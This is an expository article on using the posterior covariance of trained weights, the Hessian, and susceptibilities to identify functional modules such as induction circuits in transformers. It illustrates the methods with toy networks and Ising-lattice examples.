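# Finding functional modules in neural networks from the posterior covariance of their weights

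## Trained weights as a distribution, and what counts as a module

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which measures how badly the network predicts its training data, and ends with one setting. Many slightly different settings would have worked almost as well. One can therefore change the trained weights at random, favour the changes that keep the loss low, and record which weights vary together. Statisticians call this record a posterior covariance. It interests researchers because weights that vary together might also work together, in which case researchers could use the record to find the network's functional parts without having to guess them beforehand.

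Most of the research is on transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Its attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and its MLP layers process each position separately. A component is a named subset of the weights, such as one attention head or one MLP layer. A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together carry out one identified computation.

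The standard example is the induction circuit, which completes repeated sequences, such as by predicting "c" after "a b c a b". *What Survives the Reset* (2026) describes its two steps. A previous-token head in an early layer attends from each position to the one before it and stores which token was there, so the position of "c" also holds the information that "b" came before. At the final "b", an induction head in a later layer attends to the position with "b" stored as its predecessor and copies the token there, "c", to the output. The mechanism does not depend on what the tokens mean. It needs two layers because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, the token to copy and the token that should trigger the copying share no information at the start.

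There is good causal evidence that induction heads matter. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an ablation, an experiment that removes the output of some components to see what changes. When the outputs of all induction heads were set to zero, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights predicted synthetic token sequences at chance level. A model with 3 billion weights stayed above chance but did far worse than before. Zeroing the same number of other heads had little or no effect.

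Much of the work on posterior covariances uses the same small transformer, trained on ordinary text, from *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024). It has about 3 million weights and two layers, with sixteen attention heads in total and no MLP layers. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) lists heads 0:1 and 0:4 (layer, then head) as previous-token heads and 1:6 and 1:7 as induction heads. Any method for finding modules can be checked against these four known heads.

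### Why one network can stand for a distribution

Some changes to a network's weights don't affect its output. For example, an attention head's output stays the same if we double the weights it uses to extract information from a position and halve the weights it uses to write the result. Other changes have very little effect. A direction in weight space is called flat if the loss hardly changes along it, and trained networks have many flat directions.

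Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, measure how much room these directions leave. They take the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than a tolerance ε, and measure how fast it shrinks as ε does. For two weights with the loss $w_1^2+w_2^2$, a round bowl, the volume shrinks in proportion to ε. For the flatter loss $w_1^2w_2^4$, it shrinks only as $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. If ε becomes ten thousand times smaller, the volume falls to a ten-thousandth of its size in the bowl, but only to about a tenth in the flatter case. The exponent (1 and 1/4 here) is the local learning coefficient, an effective count of the weight directions that the data constrain. Lau and colleagues argue that neural networks resemble the flatter case.

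More recent measurements also show that networks need fewer directions in weight space than they have weights. In *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) trained "student" networks of various widths to imitate a fixed "teacher", then counted how many directions they needed to rebuild each student's performance. Each extra neuron added 21 weights, but only 10.8 needed directions while the student was narrower than the teacher and 1.7 beyond that width. On handwritten digits, the count never levelled off, though it remained a small fraction of the weights. Deleting single weights or whole neurons did not reveal this surplus, apparently because each flat or steep direction mixes weights from all over the network. This mixing could also complicate a search for modules made of whole attention heads.

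*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) proposes treating a pretrained model as a distribution over weight settings. Gan and Isola added small random noise to the weights of language models and found that many of the noisy copies beat the original on a given task, with a larger share doing so in larger models. Selecting the best copies and combining their answers by vote produced big gains, which they attributed to task-specialised settings near the trained weights. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) got similar gains with the weights frozen, by adding random biases to the output scores. On one mathematics benchmark, this raised a 7-billion-weight model from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for noise in the weights. The noisy copies are therefore good evidence that nearby settings can perform the task, but poor evidence that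 the region around the trained weights has any particular structure. Gan and Isola also drew the noise for each weight independently, so the covariance between any two weights in their distribution is zero by construction, whatever the network has learned.

For the covariances to carry information, the loss has to influence which settings count. The local posterior, in the form Lau and colleagues gave it, does this:

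$$p(w)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(-t\,L(w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\,|w-w^*|^2\Big)$$

Here $w$ is a setting of all the weights, $L(w)$ is its loss and $w^*$ is the trained setting. The inverse temperature $t$ sets how strongly the distribution penalises loss. At $t=1000$, ignoring the second term, a setting with 0.001 more loss than $w^*$ is about 37% as probable as $w^*$, and one with 0.01 more loss is about 22,000 times less probable. The localisation strength $\gamma$ sets how strongly the distribution pulls samples back towards $w^*$. Along a perfectly flat direction, only this pull limits the samples, which spread with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$. Papers usually write $n\beta$ for $t$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. At $\beta=1$ the first term is the one in Bayes' theorem, which is why the distribution is called a posterior.

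Neither $\gamma$ nor $t$ has an obviously correct value. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) recommends a $\gamma$ that lets the samples cover the whole minimum around $w^*$ without reaching neighbouring minima, and looks for a range of settings over which the estimates are stable. In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) describe $t$ as a "resolution dial" because it sets the size below which patterns in the data do not affect estimates of the local learning coefficient. If the same holds for covariances, those measured at a low $t$ would reflect only the network's response to the most common patterns and would not reveal a circuit that handles a rare one.

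The local posterior is a construction, and nobody claims that training draws weights from it. The theory also assumes that $w^*$ is a true minimum, which the end point of a training run usually isn't. Hoogland and colleagues apply the theory anyway and report stable estimates as long as $\gamma$ is large enough. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for restricting the posterior to one neighbourhood. Sampling all of weight space is infeasible, and the object of interest is one particular trained network.

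### Four meanings of "module"

A module is a group of components that depend on each other more than on the rest of the network. This definition is ambiguous because "depend" has at least four meanings in the literature.

Weights may fluctuate together. Under the local posterior every pair of weights has a covariance, the average product of their deviations from their own means, and the matrix Σ of all these numbers is the weight covariance. In this sense the induction circuit would be a module if weights in heads 0:1 and 0:4 had unusually large covariances with weights in 1:6 and 1:7. (What such a covariance says about function is a separate and harder matter.)

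A module may instead be a set of components that respond similarly to data. Baker and colleagues estimate how a slight shift in the training data, say towards computer code, would change the average of a loss tied to each head under the local posterior. They call this response a susceptibility, and it is a posterior covariance between two losses rather than two weights. Their probes include induction patterns, in which a pair of tokens recurs later in the text. The second token follows the first no more than 5% of the time in general, so a model can hardly predict it except by looking back. Heads with similar responses across many such probes belong together.

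A third group of researchers studies what happens when components are removed. Some behaviours survive until several components are removed at once, and those components then form a unit. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, classify the ways components combine by analogy with logic gates. Two components in an OR gate back each other up, so the effect stops only when both are gone. In an AND gate, removing either one stops the effect, and in what they call an ADDER gate, each removal takes away part of it. The two steps of the induction circuit run in series, so one would expect them to behave like an AND gate. But the two induction heads might well back each other up, and an experimenter who removed them one at a time could then wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

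Neuroscience has a stricter version of the removal test called double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs one function and spares another, while damage to a second part does the reverse. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, applied this test to recurrent networks trained on eleven cognitive tasks. In one type of network, assigning single neurons to each of two unrelated tasks gave a dissociation score of 0.00. When the parts could be directions that mix many neurons, the score rose to 0.37 for rotations and 0.47 for more general linear maps. Saha, Bergen and Khosla studied directions in the network's activity, whereas Matveev and colleagues studied directions in its weights, but both results suggest that functional parts need not match the pieces an engineer would name.

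Lastly, a module may be a group with dense connections inside it and sparse ones outside. Network scientists score a division into groups by its modularity, which *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) writes as

$$Q=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{ij}\Big(A_{ij}-\frac{k_ik_j}{2m}\Big)\,\delta(c_i,c_j)$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection between units $i$ and $j$, $k_i$ the total strength of unit $i$'s connections, $m$ the total over the network, and $\delta$ equals 1 when both units are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The subtracted term is the strength one would expect by chance. The formula accepts any matrix. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) computes it once from the connection weights of a network and once from the correlations in its activity, and treats the results as two different properties.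 For the induction circuit the wiring alone says little, since every head in the second layer can read what every head in the first has written.

Researchers using the covariance method hope that weights which fluctuate together belong to components that must be removed together to break a behaviour, but the definitions don't guarantee this. One reason for doubt is that an ablation silences a head completely, which usually amounts to moving its weights far outside the region that the local posterior covers. A backup that takes over only after a head is removed may have no effect on small fluctuations around the intact network.

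### Reading structure from fluctuations in physics and biology

The hope of finding modules this way has a precedent in protein research. A protein is a chain of residues that moves constantly, and some stretches move together. *Protein dynamic communities from elastic network models* describes the usual procedure, which builds a graph with residues as nodes and the correlations of their motions as edge weights, then looks for strongly connected blocks. *Molecular architecture and functional dynamics of the pre-incision complex* uses it to divide a DNA-repair complex into "dynamically independent functional modules". Its graph joins only residues that stay in contact for at least 75% of the simulation, so the modules depend on physical proximity as well as covariance.

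Geneticists do something similar with gene activity. In *Physiological and Transcriptomic Analyses Reveal Commonalities and Specificities in Wheat*, the researchers correlated the activity of 9,924 wheat genes across all their samples and treated clusters of at least 30 highly correlated genes as modules. Wang and colleagues cite this kind of reasoning as a model for their work on networks. The protein correlations come from the spontaneous motion of one molecule, like weights fluctuating under the local posterior, whereas the gene correlations come from differences between samples, which is closer to components responding alike to data.

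The fluctuation–dissipation theorem from physics links the two. It equates a system's response to a small push with a covariance in the system without the push, up to a constant factor. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, illustrate this with the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet. The model is a grid of spins, each +1 or −1, in which neighbours that agree have lower energy. The probability of an arrangement with energy $H$ is proportional to $e^{-\beta H}$, so energy corresponds to the loss and β to $t$.

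Their grid measures 20 by 20. A column of missing spins down the middle forms a wall, with one spin left in place as a gap. The left and right edges are also joined, which gives the two halves a second connection. Elliott and Murfet chose one probe spin in the left half, drew 20,000 arrangements at each of a range of temperatures, and computed the covariance of the probe with the sum of all spins in each half. They wanted to see whether they could tell from these two covariances which half the probe was in.

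Whether the covariances show the wall depends on the temperature. Up to about β = 0.2 the spins are nearly independent and both covariances are small. Between 0.3 and 0.4 the covariance with the left half grows quickly while the wall keeps the other small, and their ratio reaches a maximum of more than 25 near β = 0.35. Close to the critical point, β ≈ 0.44, correlations extend through the gap and across the whole grid. The ratio falls towards 1, so the covariances no longer show the wall. At higher β both measured covariances collapse, but only because the sampler gets stuck with nearly all spins pointing one way. The true distribution contains both alignments and has large covariances. A small measured covariance can therefore mean either that two variables are independent or that the sampler got stuck. Elliott and Murfet liken the stuck sampler to the local posterior, which also stays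 in one basin.

A second lattice has three regions: an open left half A, and two right-hand regions B and C with a complete wall between them. At β = 0.44, each of six probes covaried most with its own region (about 25 to 41), and probes in B and C had almost no covariance with each other's region (0 to 1). Both had moderate covariance with A, through which any influence between them must pass. But a probe in the upper part of A had a covariance of 15 with neighbouring B and 3 with C. No wall separates A from B, so the covariances there decline gradually and a sharp boundary would be the analyst's choice. A temperature that reveals the parts of one system also won't necessarily work on another. The value β = 0.44 worked well here but badly on the first lattice, probably because this wall has no gap and the outer edges are closed.

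The lattice is an easy test because the experimenters built the wall and knew where to look. It also resembles weight covariance more than it resembles most of what people have measured in networks, because the covarying quantities are the spins themselves, which correspond to weights. When Elliott and Murfet apply the scheme to a neural network, components replace the regions and data points replace the probes, and the covariance is then between losses.

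## What the covariance of two weights says about their function

Spins on Elliott and Murfet's lattice covary because the energy is higher when neighbours differ. Weights covary similarly, because changing two of them together can raise the loss by more or less than the sum of the increases from changing each separately. Near the trained weights, a simple formula relates this effect to the covariance, so we can use small examples to check how much can be learned about function from a covariance.

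### The formula for the weight covariance

If $w^*$ is a minimum, the loss close to it is approximately a bowl,

$$L(w)\;\approx\;L(w^*)+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta,\qquad \delta=w-w^*,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Putting this into the local posterior turns its exponent into $-\tfrac12\delta^{\top}(tH+\gamma I)\,\delta$, with $I$ the identity matrix. A distribution of this form is Gaussian, and its covariance is the inverse of the matrix in the middle:

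$$\Sigma=(tH+\gamma I)^{-1}$$

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) uses the same Gaussian but defines the loss as the divergence of the altered model's predictions from the trained model's. The trained weights are then an exact minimum of this loss, and $H$ becomes the Fisher matrix.

For two groups of weights A and B, the block $H_{AB}$ of the Hessian is their cross-curvature. Ji and colleagues show that if A moves by $u$ and B by $v$, the change in loss from the joint move, minus the changes from the two separate moves, is $u^{\top}H_{AB}\,v$ to leading order. If this is zero for every $u$ and $v$, and A and B together make up the whole network, then $tH+\gamma I$ splits into two blocks. Its inverse, the covariance matrix, splits in the same way, so no weight in A covaries with a weight in B.

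The formula also shows that the directions in which the loss is flattest contribute most to the covariance. Along a direction in which the loss has curvature $\lambda$, the variance is $1/(t\lambda+\gamma)$. With $t=100$ and $\gamma=1$, this is about 0.01 for $\lambda=1$ and exactly 1 for a flat direction. Elliott and Murfet derive the corresponding result for large $t$ without the pull towards $w^*$, and reach the same conclusion. Since trained networks have many flat directions, Σ mostly reflects weight changes that the data don't constrain.

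As long as the bowl is a good approximation, sampling gives no information that the Hessian lacks. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) points out that adding a multiple of $I$ to the Hessian, a common remedy when it has no inverse, is equivalent to the same pull towards the trained weights. Sampling then has only the practical advantage of avoiding the full Hessian, which has about nine trillion entries for a model with 3 million weights.

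### Why the precision matrix is needed too

Two weights can covary without any cross-curvature between them. Take three weights $a$, $b$ and $c$, all trained to 1, and suppose that one part of the data fixes the sum $a+b$ while another part fixes $b+c$:

$$L=\tfrac12(a+b-2)^2+\tfrac12(b+c-2)^2$$

No term contains both $a$ and $c$, but if $a$ rises, $b$ has to fall to keep the first sum fixed, and then $c$ has to rise to keep the second fixed. With $t=100$ and $\gamma=1$, the formula gives $a$ and $c$ a correlation of +0.97, almost as strong as the −0.99 between $a$ and $b$.

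The precision matrix, the inverse of Σ, removes this indirect link. In the Gaussian case it is $tH+\gamma I$, so its entry for $a$ and $c$ is zero, which means $a$ and $c$ are independent once $b$ is fixed. Dividing each off-diagonal entry by the square root of the product of the two matching diagonal entries and reversing the sign gives the partial correlation, which is the correlation between two weights with all the others held fixed. Here it is −0.70 for $a$ and $b$ and 0 for $a$ and $c$.

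An indirect link needn't be this strong. Regions B and C of Elliott and Murfet's second lattice were linked only through A, and they had almost no covariance. The size of a covariance doesn't show whether the link is direct.

An analyst looking for a whole circuit would want the covariance matrix, because it includes indirect links. For example, a previous-token head and an induction head that communicate through a third component belong to the same circuit. The precision matrix is more useful for finding which components are directly connected.

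### Three small networks

The examples below all use $t=100$, $\gamma=1$, weights trained to 1, and half the squared error as the loss.

Consider a network with output $ab$, in which two weights act in series, as the two steps of the induction circuit do. Near $a=b=1$, raising either weight by a small amount raises the output by the same amount, so every entry of $H$ is 1 and

$$\Sigma=\frac{1}{\gamma(2t+\gamma)}\begin{pmatrix}t+\gamma&-t\\-t&t+\gamma\end{pmatrix}$$

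The correlation is $-t/(t+\gamma)=-0.990$. It is negative because a fall in $b$ can compensate for a rise in $a$, leaving the output almost unchanged. Weights that work together can therefore move in opposite directions, so the size of the correlation matters, not its sign. Compensation also lets the weights vary more. The standard deviation of $a$ is 0.10 when $b$ is fixed at 1 and 0.71 when $b$ is free.

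The size of the correlation depends on the analyst's settings as well as on the network. At $\gamma=100$, the same two weights have a correlation of only −0.5.

The bowl is also a poor approximation here. The weights that keep the output at 1 lie on the curve $ab=1$ rather than a straight line, and with a standard deviation of 0.71 the samples spread far enough for the bend to matter. Numerical integration over the branch of the curve that contains the trained weights gives a correlation of about −0.83.

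If the sum $a+b$ replaces the product, the weights act in parallel, and each can make up for a loss in the other. The output again rises equally with either weight, so $H$ and Σ are the same as before. The correlation is again −0.990, this time with no approximation error.

The covariance formula therefore gives the same result for two steps in series, $ab$, and two redundant parts in parallel, $a+b$. If $a=1+u$ and $b=1+v$, the product is $1+u+v+uv$ and the sum is $2+u+v$, and the extra term $uv$ doesn't affect the Hessian at the minimum. But the two behave differently under ablation, since setting $a$ to zero reduces the product from 1 to 0 and the sum only from 2 to 1. Chen and colleagues would call the product an AND gate and the sum an ADDER gate. Ji and colleagues prove the general result that two models can have identical predictions at the trained weights and identical Fisher matrices,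 yet differ in how their components interact.

The exact posteriors do differ, with correlations of −0.83 and −0.99. This difference is little help in practice, because a parallel pair that matters less to the loss could also have a correlation of −0.83.

The last network has two separate mechanisms:

$$y=a_1b_1x_1+a_2b_2x_2$$

The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Neither mechanism has a weight on the other's input, so an engineer would surely call them separate modules. The output changes by $x_1$ for a unit change in $a_1$ and by $x_2$ for a unit change in $a_2$, so the cross-curvature between these weights is the average of $x_1x_2$. This average is 0.5, which means the mechanisms are linked solely by the correlation between their inputs.

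| Pair | Correlation, γ = 1 | Correlation, γ = 100 | Partial correlation, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ and $b_1$ (same mechanism) | −0.987 | −0.45 | −0.990 |
| $a_1$ and $a_2$ (different mechanisms) | −0.003 | −0.09 | −0.495 |
| $a_1+b_1$ and $a_2+b_2$ | −0.50 | −0.33 | |

At $\gamma=1$ the correlations of single weights reveal the two mechanisms almost perfectly, because flat directions dominate the variance. Raising $a_1$ while lowering $b_1$ does not change the loss, so the variance along that direction is 1, about 150 times the variance along the stiff direction in which both rise. The mechanisms are linked only in the stiff directions. The link is clear in the correlation of the sums, but the free movement of $a_1$ against $b_1$ masks it in the correlation of $a_1$ with $a_2$.

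Precision does worse than covariance here. In the chain $a$–$b$–$c$, covariance showed a link that wasn't in the loss, and precision removed it. In this network, precision shows a link between mechanisms that comes only from the data and is half as strong as the link inside each mechanism. Covariance nearly hides this link, but only when $\gamma$ is much smaller than $t$. At $\gamma=100$, the correlation between mechanisms has grown to a fifth of the correlation within them. An analyst who first discarded the flat directions, hoping to keep only the weights that matter, would bring the link back at −0.50.

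Both matrices also depend on the choice of coordinates. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) considers a weight matrix written as a product, $W=AB^{\top}$, and derives the covariance between entries of $W$ when all entries of $A$ and $B$ vary independently. Two entries in the same row of $W$ covary because they share factors from $A$. If $A$ and $B$ have one column each, and every entry has mean 1 and variance 0.01, the correlation is about 0.50. The same network therefore has strongly correlated weights when described by $W$, even though the入 entries of $A$ and $B$ are independent. The pull towards $w^*$ also depends on the coordinates, because it treats a change of 0.1 in a large weight the same as in a tiny one. Ji and colleagues address this by measuring each change relative to the typical size of the weights in its matrix.

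### The argument from separate function to separate fluctuation

The case for finding modules this way is that parts with separate functions should fluctuate separately. If so, weights that fluctuate together don't have separate functions. Wang and colleagues call similar reasoning "guilt-by-association", but they apply it to responses to data, not to weights that covary. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

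1. If two groups of weights have separate functions, their effects on the output don't overlap, on average over the data.
2. If the effects don't overlap, the loss has no cross-curvature between the groups.
3. If there is no cross-curvature, there is no covariance.

"Overlap" has an exact meaning. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, take as the loss the squared difference between a network's outputs and those of the trained network. At the trained weights the Hessian is then, up to a constant factor,

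$$H_{ij}=\frac1n\sum_{x}\sum_k\frac{\partial f_k(x)}{\partial w_i}\,\frac{\partial f_k(x)}{\partial w_j}$$

where $f_k(x)$ is output $k$ on input $x$ and $n$ is the number of inputs. Each entry multiplies the output's sensitivity to one weight by its sensitivity to another and averages over the data. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) describes the size of a cross-block in the same way, as the alignment of two blocks' output sensitivities.

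The sensitivities don't overlap if the two groups never act on the same input, or if they affect different outputs. A mechanism used only for French and one used only for computer code would meet this condition, but many separate mechanisms don't, as the last network showed. The premise can fail even when the inputs are uncorrelated. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent, each with mean 1 and variance 1, the average of $x_1x_2$ is 1 and the average of $x_1^2$ is 2, so the overlap is again half its maximum. Any two mechanisms that tend to push the same output in the same direction would have this problem.

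The layout of a transformer makes overlap hard to avoid. In *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures*, Bolshim and Kugaevskikh (2026) derive the Hessian for a network that splits into two branches and then merges them. Neither branch feeds the other, but the loss can still have cross-curvature between them, even if the merge only adds them, because both affect whatever comes after it. Attention heads in the same layer are branches of this kind. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh remark that the Hessian need not be block-diagonal just because the heads are computed independently, since they share their inputs, the output projection and the loss.

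The remark follows from the algebra, but they did not test it on a multi-head transformer. They trained small branching networks to classify images and measured the curvature with respect to the layers' outputs instead of their weights. In all four variants they tried with branches two layers deep, cross-branch curvature after training was greater between distant layers than between close ones.

Other evidence suggests that heads are largely separate. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) reports that in transformers the Hessian within a layer's query and key weights (which determine where a head attends) is close to block-diagonal, with one block per head, and attributes this to the heads' parallel computation. The two findings are compatible, because the entries linking different heads can be small without being zero. Also, this Hessian covers weights within one layer,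 whereas the induction circuit depends on the link between heads in different layers. *Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation* (2026) found correlations between layers in different transformer blocks in an approximate Hessian of OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million weights. These correlations are much weaker in the last group of transformer blocks.

But blocks in the Hessian needn't reflect anything the network has learned. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks*, found a nearly block-diagonal Hessian in untrained networks with random weights. One network had 8 hidden neurons and 500 output classes, and its Hessian had 508 blocks, one for each hidden neuron and one for each class. The blocks remained throughout training.

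Dong and colleagues prove that a large number of classes $C$ is enough to produce such blocks. The off-diagonal blocks shrink relative to the diagonal ones in proportion to $1/C$ in linear models, and to $1/\sqrt{C}$ in the hidden layer of a one-hidden-layer network. For example, consider a linear classifier that gives every class the same probability. With cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers and language models, the curvature between two classes' weights is proportional to $-1/C^2$ and the curvature within one class to $(1/C)(1-1/C)$, so their ratio has magnitude $1/(C-1)$. Language models choose among tens of thousands of tokens, so this result suggests that they would have strong blocks whatever they had learned.

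An older explanation is that training produces the pattern. According to *Better Hessians Matter*, cross-entropy multiplies the off-diagonal entries by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability, and this factor goes to zero as the network becomes confident. Dong and colleagues object that the same factor multiplies the diagonal blocks, and that the pattern also appears at random initialisation and under squared error. Their objection seems right. They do find that an initial striped pattern in the curvature between layers fades during training with cross-entropy. A block that is already present in an untrained network is therefore weak evidence of a functional module.

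The second premise, from no overlap to no cross-curvature, holds exactly only at a true minimum of the loss of the right kind. Otherwise the Hessian has an additional part that depends on the network's remaining errors. This part can be large. In a toy attention model that Bolshim and Kugaevskikh trained, the overlap of sensitivities was less than 2% as large as the total cross-curvature between queries and keys. That model still made considerable errors, and the additional part would vanish if its predictions were perfect. Bushnaq and colleagues and Ji and colleagues both avoid this problem by comparing the altered network with the trained network instead of with the correct answers. The covariance then describes which changes preserve the network's behaviour, including its mistakes, rather than its performance.

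The third premise is a theorem for Gaussians, but it concerns the whole network, so two groups without direct cross-curvature can still covary through a third, as $a$ and $c$ did. The premise also requires the posterior to stay near one setting of the weights. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) shows that under the unrestricted posterior, swapping interchangeable neurons is enough to make their weights covary.

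The argument is therefore sound for mechanisms that act on different data or different outputs, as long as no third group links them and the bowl is a good approximation. For mechanisms that share data and outputs, a covariance may only mean that they are active at the same time. Even a perfect version of the argument would only show that parts that fluctuate together aren't separate, since parts that fluctuate separately might still not be separate.

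### When the Hessian is singular

Backup mechanisms show how badly that reverse inference can fail. Ji and colleagues give the example of a network with output $a+b-ab$, trained to $a=b=1$. Setting either weight to zero leaves the output at 1, and setting both to zero reduces it to 0. This is an OR gate. With $u=a-1$ and $v=b-1$ the output is $1-uv$, and the squared error is

$$L=u^2v^2$$

All second derivatives of this loss are zero at the minimum, so the Hessian has no inverse and the formula for Σ reduces to $I/\gamma$. According to the formula, the loss constrains neither weight and the two weights are unrelated.

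Each weight is free on its own, since the loss is zero for every value of $u$ when $v=0$, but the two aren't free together. For a given $u$, the exact local posterior of $v$ is a Gaussian with variance $1/(2tu^2+\gamma)$. With $t=100$ and $\gamma=1$, the standard deviation of $v$ is 1 if $u=0$ and 0.07 if $u=1$. So knowing one weight tells us a lot about the other.

Yet their covariance is exactly zero, and better sampling wouldn't change that. The loss is the same for $u$ and $-u$, so every product $uv$ has an equally probable counterpart with the opposite sign. Zero covariance would imply independence if the weights were jointly Gaussian, but they aren't. The precision matrix misses the link too, because the covariance matrix is diagonal and so is its inverse. An analyst would have to use another statistic, such as the correlation between $u^2$ and $v^2$, which is about −0.16. The variance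 of each weight is also only 0.29, while the formula predicts 1.

In this example, covariance completely fails to find the backup heads that single ablations miss. The example is extreme because it requires the backup to be perfect. If removing one part reduced the output even slightly, as with the sum $a+b$, the Hessian would contain some trace of the link.

Elliott and Murfet explain what survives in general. When $H$ is singular, $H^{-1}$ does not exist, but posterior covariances still do, and one can still estimate them by sampling. Near the minimum there are coordinates in which the loss separates into two parts. One is an ordinary bowl, for which the Gaussian results hold, and the other contains only cubic and higher terms. Everything that distinguishes the exact posterior from the formula along the flat directions comes from this second part. (How large these terms are in trained networks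 is a matter for measurement.)

Whether a direction counts as flat also depends on $t$. Bushnaq and colleagues discuss the loss $c^2w^2+w^4$ with small $c$, where the quadratic term is larger only very near the minimum. Take $c=0.1$, $t=100$ and $\gamma=1$. The formula uses only the quadratic term of the loss and gives $w$ a variance of 0.33. The exact variance is about 0.03, because the samples reach the region where $w^4$ dominates. The two terms are equal at $w=0.1$, where each contributes 0.0001 to the loss, so the formula works only if $t$ is well above 10,000. In such cases covariance and curvature measure different things, and the samples show more accurately how far the weight can move.

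The local learning coefficient can detect the kind of backup that covariance misses. It is usually estimated as $t$ times the average excess loss under the local posterior. Ji and colleagues prove that if the loss is a quadratic bowl, the estimate for a group of components is at most the sum of the estimates for its members, each taken with the others fixed. For $a+b$, each weight alone gives 0.495 and the two together give 0.498, because both affect the loss only through their sum. For $u^2v^2$, each weight alone gives 0, but the two together give about 0.35. A quadratic loss cannot produce a joint estimate above the sum, so such an estimate is evidence of a dependence that the Hessian does not contain.

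## Whether to correlate weights, components or inputs

Any two quantities that depend on the weights have a covariance under the local posterior, so we can use weight samples to estimate more than the weight covariance Σ. Most published results use losses instead of weights. There are three main options. Correlating pairs of weights gives Σ, correlating the losses on pairs of inputs gives the loss kernel, and correlating a loss tied to one component with the loss on one input gives the susceptibility matrix.

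Correlating weights, components or inputs can give completely different results for the same network. Suppose the weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ in the chain from the last section are all trained to 1, with $t=100$ and $\gamma=1$, and each weight is a component. Half the inputs have the loss $\ell_1=(a+b-2)^2$ and the other half have $\ell_2=(b+c-2)^2$, which gives the same average loss as before.

| Matrix | What is compared | Correlation |
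|---|---|---|
| Weight covariance | $a$ and $c$ | +0.97 |
| Loss kernel | the two kinds of input | 0.00001 |
| Susceptibility matrix | the responses of $a$ and $c$ to the two kinds of input | −1 |

So $a$ and $c$ are almost perfectly correlated, but they respond to data in opposite ways, and the losses on the inputs they process are nearly uncorrelated. All three results are correct.

### Weight against weight

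For the small two-layer transformer with 3 million weights, Σ has about 4.5 trillion distinct entries. To compare components, an analyst would divide the matrix into blocks, one for each pair of attention heads. Only 120 of these pairs consist of two different heads. If the block for such a pair has large entries, the weights of the two heads fluctuate together, either directly or through a third component.

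Σ doesn't show the function of weights that move together. In the chain, it shows that $a$ and $c$ move together, but not that $a$ matters for one kind of input and $c$ for the other. An analyst who found a module this way would need another experiment to learn its function.

### Why a covariance is also a response to data

The other two matrices bring in the data, and both rest on the fluctuation–dissipation theorem. Suppose we replace a small fraction $h$ of the training data with data of another kind. If the average loss is $L$ on the old data and $L'$ on the new, the loss becomes $L+h\,\Delta L$, where $\Delta L=L'-L$. The local posterior then gains a factor $e^{-th\Delta L(w)}$. For any quantity $\phi(w)$, the new average is

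$$\langle\phi\rangle_h=\frac{\langle\phi\,e^{-th\Delta L}\rangle}{\langle e^{-th\Delta L}\rangle}\;\approx\;\frac{\langle\phi\rangle-th\langle\phi\,\Delta L\rangle}{1-th\langle\Delta L\rangle}\;\approx\;\langle\phi\rangle-th\Big(\langle\phi\,\Delta L\rangle-\langle\phi\rangle\langle\Delta L\rangle\Big)$$

where angle brackets without a subscript are averages under the original local posterior. The last bracket is a covariance. The susceptibility is the rate of change divided by $t$:

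$$\chi=\frac1t\,\frac{d\langle\phi\rangle_h}{dh}\Big|_{h=0}=-\mathrm{Cov}[\phi,\Delta L]$$

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) explains this as a reweighting of the samples. Changing the data makes settings with an above-average $\Delta L$ less probable and the others more probable, so the average of $\phi$ moves only if $\phi$ covaries with $\Delta L$. For example, suppose two settings are equally probable, one with $\phi=0.2$ and $\Delta L=0.02$, the other with $\phi=0.1$ and $\Delta L=-0.02$. With $t=100$ and $h=0.01$, their probabilities become 49% and 51%, and the average of $\phi$ falls from 0.150 to 0.149. The covariance is 0.001, so the formula also gives a fall of 0.001.

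We can therefore predict the response to any small change in the data from samples drawn once, with the original data. If the new data consist of a single input $z$ with loss $\ell_z$, then $\Delta L=\ell_z-L$, and the response to a whole dataset is the average of the responses to its members. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) applies the same identity to a change that isn't a mixture, in which a physical parameter of the data varies, such as the density of occupied sites on a lattice.

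The theorem describes how the local posterior would respond, which isn't necessarily how a retrained network would. (Hitchcock and colleagues did retrain one model, and its learning speed changed in the direction they had predicted.)

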